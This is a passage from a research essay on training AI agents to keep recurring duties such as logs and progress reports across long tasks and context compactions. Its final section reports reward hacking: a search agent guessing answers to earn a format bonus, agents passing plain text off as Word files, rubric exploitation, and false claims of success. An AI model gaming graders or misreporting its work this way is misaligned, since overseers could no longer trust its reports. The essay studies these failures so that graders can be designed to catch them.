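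A third stage of *Rufus-Air* trains the model to search the web, and the system prompt includes an instruction to track progress explicitly after every round of research. The reward covers the final answer, a minimum of two successful tool calls, malformed calls and running out of budget, but no term in it depends on whether the model meets this standing obligation to track progress.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since the primary task can succeed even if the agent neglects a standing obligation. Experiments also find that agents can succeed at a task without complying with its requirements. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models written procedures to carry out with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps. *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark,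 calls it a "false-pass" when the agent achieves the customer's goal but breaks the required process.

Records that the agent itself needs are an exception. A good log may help the agent avoid repeating work after compaction, so training on very long tasks could encourage it to keep notes. But those notes would be for finishing the migration and might leave out what the team would need to reverse it.

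The third premise is easy to overstate, because an agent with no reason to keep a duty may also have no reason to drop it. Many of these recipes use GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the others at the same task. In *AutoCompact* (2026), for example, everything the model writes in an attempt shares one score. Suppose an agent attempts the migration eight times and succeeds four times, and each success counts +1 and each failure −1. If the agent kept the log in three of the successes and three of the failures, the effects on logging cancel out. Apart from chance, training then leaves the agent about as likely to keep the log as it was before.

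Evidence on whether outcome training weakens instruction-following is mixed. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training on maths problems improved reasoning but made models worse at following instructions. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) reported that a different training method could improve instruction-following without reducing reasoning ability. In *Rufus-Air*, scores on IFEval, which tests whether single replies follow checkable rules, went from 94.7% to 96.2% after the general agent stage and to 95.7% after the coding stage. Outcome-only training did no visible harm there, but IFEval doesn't measure whether the model would still be keeping a log after 200 tool calls.

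Some training methods discourage agents from producing long outputs. *ExecCritic* (2026) penalises unnecessarily long successful runs by an agent that writes tests, and *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trains coding agents to use less text. But *Rufus-Air* penalises length only in its reasoning stage, and its general agent runs grew from about 14,000 to 16,500 tokens during training, so rewarding success alone doesn't necessarily lead to shorter runs.

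The argument therefore explains well why training wouldn't create a habit of logging, but it explains less well why agents would lose that habit. It also doesn't explain why models in StageIF reported much more reliably at the end of a task than in the middle, since neither report helped with the task. Perhaps their training rewarded good final messages.

### Training across compactions

Training could also affect whether a duty survives compaction. *AutoCompact* scores the decision to compact, the summary and everything after it on whether the task succeeded. On the incentive argument, that would teach a model to write summaries that help finish the task. Salle and colleagues suggested that summaries lose process instructions because they focus on finishing the task, so this training could make the loss worse.

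*RECAP* adds a more direct measure of a summary's quality. A good summary, on this view, leaves the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. The harness compacts the context, the agent continues, and the training software then works out how likely the same model would have been to write the same text with the full history in view. The "distortion" caused by a summary m is the expected total difference:

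D(m) = E [ Σᵢ KL( π(· | compacted context, sᵢ) ‖ π(· | full history, sᵢ) ) ]

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and sᵢ is everything since the compaction up to token i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The sum covers the agent's own tokens until the next compaction or the end of the run. Training rewards summaries with low distortion. It also adjusts each later action a by

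log [ π(a | full history) / π(a | compacted context) ].

In principle, this method could protect a duty. Suppose the agent has just made its 23rd schema change, and its summary omits the log. It skips the log entry and goes straight to the next change with probability 0.95, but with the full history that probability would have been 0.10, and it would otherwise have written the entry. Treating that choice as a single action, the adjustment is log(0.10/0.95), or about −2.25, which discourages skipping the entry. But if the agent would also have skipped the entry 95% of the time with the full history, the adjustment is zero, because the method preserves existing behaviour even when the agent already neglects the duty. The method also gives an early summary no credit or blame for what happens after the next compaction, so it may miss a duty that falls due only once every few hours.

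The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a 32,000-token context window and up to three compactions per run. Compared with training on task success alone, the full method raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on 150 research questions and from 46.8% to 51.1% on 500 programming tasks. Neither of the two training signals alone raised accuracy by more than 2.1 points, and rewarding summaries without adjusting later actions lowered accuracy on the research questions by 1.5 points.

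None of these results measures whether duties were retained. *RECAP* reports accuracy, tool calls, tokens and summary length. The harness also kept the original task prompt word for word, so the duties in it couldn't have been lost.

Yet the prompts did require the agent to explain, before each tool call, what it had learned and why the next call was useful. In the programming tasks, the trained agent averaged about 146 calls per run, so it was supposed to give about 146 explanations. Counting the explanations before and after training, and before and after each compaction, would show whether the agent kept up a recurring duty that training didn't reward. The existing transcripts may be enough for this count.

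*CompactionRL* (2026) reports that trained summaries keep more of the detail needed to continue the implementation. *SuffiCE* (2026) describes joint training of the agent and its summaries as immature, because it is hard to start and generalises poorly.

### Training on instructions and procedures

Several methods reward models for following instructions. Before its agent training stages, *Rufus-Air* trains on 14,000 single requests with 2 to 6 checkable rules each, and on 13,000 conversations averaging 6.1 turns. Another model plays the user in these conversations, adding instructions, revising them and trying to make the assistant fail. Some conversations include a system prompt that the assistant must keep obeying when the user challenges it. The reward is 1 only if the reply meets every requirement.

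In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 single requests, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts, and rewarded it for the share of criteria it met. The largest gains were on tests with several turns, although none of the training involved a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time. They ran the training only once, so the exact gains are uncertain, and their employer, Surge AI, sells this kind of data. But *AdvancedIF* (2025) had also reported a gain of 6.7 points on long and layered instructions, using a model trained specifically to do the checking.

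Elkoussy and Perez come closest to training on duties. They write procedural rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of their examples is

G(search → F cite),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually", so every search must at some point be followed by a citation. The migration's log could have the same form, with schema changes in place of searches. An agent that wrote all 40 entries in the last minute would satisfy that rule, so the team would need a stricter one requiring each entry before the next change. Their current rules don't cover timing, so they couldn't score a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

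Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short tasks of 3 to 7 tool calls. Half the reward came from a compliance score, a quarter from getting the right answer, and a quarter from staying close to a reference sequence of calls. To compute the compliance score, a program checks each rule against the record of tool calls and subtracts the weighted share of rules broken from one.

These are results from all three projects on tests outside the training tasks:

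| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rufus-Air*, instruction stage | Conversations with several turns | 31.1% | 55.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Retaining earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Following a system prompt | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Compliance on unseen procedures | 62.8% | 80.3% |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Compliance with unseen tool names | 64.7% | 77.2% |

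The transfer is encouraging, since none of these models simply memorised the test's rules. But the first three rows come from conversations in which someone is waiting for a reply, and the instruction governs the reply's content. *Rufus-Air* scores only the reply to the last turn. A model trained this way can learn to remember an instruction without learning to interrupt its own work to carry it out.

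In the last two rows, the model did have to act in the right order during a task, but following the steps was itself the task because it produced the answer. Correct answers on the unseen procedures rose from 8% to 46%, so the model may have learned to solve such problems more than to follow rules for their own sake. On the full benchmark, average tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, and part of the gain in compliance came from the trained model no longer getting stuck in loops. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one small model and acknowledge that the effect may not hold for larger ones.

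Other methods grade the agent's work by checklist. *Orchard* (2026), a system for training coding agents, criticises outcome rewards for treating a lucky fix the same as a carefully tested one. It adds a score from a model that reads the whole run, with 85% of the weight on how well the agent checked its own work. During training, that score rose to 0.76, and the share of programming tasks solved rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. But testing a fix helps with the primary task, so this result is only weak evidence that training would get an agent to keep a log that doesn't help with that task.

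Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CM2*, replaced the outcome reward with a checklist for each turn of a conversation. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 8 to 12 points higher on three tests of tool use than the same model trained only on examples. A model wrote each checklist from a recorded run, so a duty neglected in that run could easily be missing from the checklist too. They also found that spreading rewards across individual steps made training less stable, because the judge's errors added noise. A program that checks for log entries would add less noise.

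Researchers have measured how well agents follow rules in repository files, but apparently have not reported results from training agents to follow them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from policy files against changes that coding agents had made to public projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, and most instructions were followed either always or never. The researchers could turn 62.9% of the suitable instructions into automatic checks, which could also serve as training rewards. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) provides 121 tasks with such checks. Ding and colleagues found that agents seldom follow all rules of this kind in one run, and they call for training on them.

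It is hard to teach an agent an instruction it never follows by reinforcement learning alone, because every attempt scores zero and the agent has no better attempt to learn from. The agent would first need examples of the duty being done, or a reward for doing part of it.

### An experiment on recurring duties

Liu and Gabriel offer PM-Bench as a place to develop training methods, but its simulated week has no demanding primary task. A better experiment would add duties to existing programming jobs. Some runs would require a log entry after each change to a file, others a report after each phase, and some would have no duty, to reveal false alarms. Copies of one model would then train on identical prompts with different rewards:

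- task success only
- task success minus a penalty per turn
- task success plus credit for each duty done correctly and on time

If the incentive argument is right, the hit rate should stay about level under the first reward, fall under the second and rise under the third. Measuring the hit rate throughout training would show whether outcome rewards make an agent worse at carrying out a duty or merely fail to teach it.

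Training would have to give partial credit. An agent with an 80% hit rate would complete all 61 of the migration's duties in only about one run in 800,000, so it would almost never earn a reward reserved for perfect runs. All-or-nothing rewards work better in *Rufus-Air*, where conversations have an average of 2.7 requirements.

The final test should use much longer jobs than the training, with several compactions, and include a duty the agent never trained on, such as saving a checkpoint every half hour. If the agent improved at saving checkpoints as well as logging, it would have learned something more general about standing instructions than how to write logs. Removing the logging instruction from some runs would show whether the agent had learned to log even when not asked to. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times and check that the primary task didn't suffer.

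Feng and colleagues successfully trained a small monitor model, ObligationGuard, to find neglected duties in other agents' transcripts. This gives some reason for optimism, but it is harder for an agent to notice its own duties in time to act on them.

### Rewarded reports and false records

An agent trained to produce reports may learn to produce whatever the grader accepts. *Rufus-Air* gave its search agent a bonus for putting an answer in the required box. The agent learned to guess without searching, so the developers removed the bonus. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that had to deliver Word documents but instead saved plain text under a Word file name. The grader read only the text and gave partial credit, and the agents did this more often as training went on. The fix was to give no reward unless the file was valid.

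A stricter grader helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even when the judge applied its checklist correctly, training could raise the score while making responses worse in ways the checklist didn't cover, such as accuracy and relevance. Judges also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues reproduced this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by giving a judge known biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it and tracks how often the training judge passes a criterion that a stronger judge rejects.

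The agent could game the scoring rule for the migration log. It would have an incentive to split one schema change into ten if each entry earned credit, or to merge changes if credit depended on the hit rate. Fixing the list of 40 changes in advance would prevent both.

The grader also has to check that the record is true. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) compares an agent's claim about its tests with a protected record of the result and with a fresh run of the tests, regardless of what the agent's screen showed. A grader could similarly compare each log entry with the database's history and try restoring each checkpoint. It should also reward an honest report of a failed phase. If only successful runs are rewarded, an agent gains nothing by admitting a failure but might fool the grader by falsely claiming success. *Signed RL Environments* lets developers give partial credit for honest reports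 on unfinished work, though its default reward is all-or-nothing.

Phase reports are harder to check because no database record can confirm that a report mentioned what the team most needed to know. A trainer could plant known problems, such as customers left without an address, and reward reports that mention them. But an agent could learn to look for those problems and leave out the rest.
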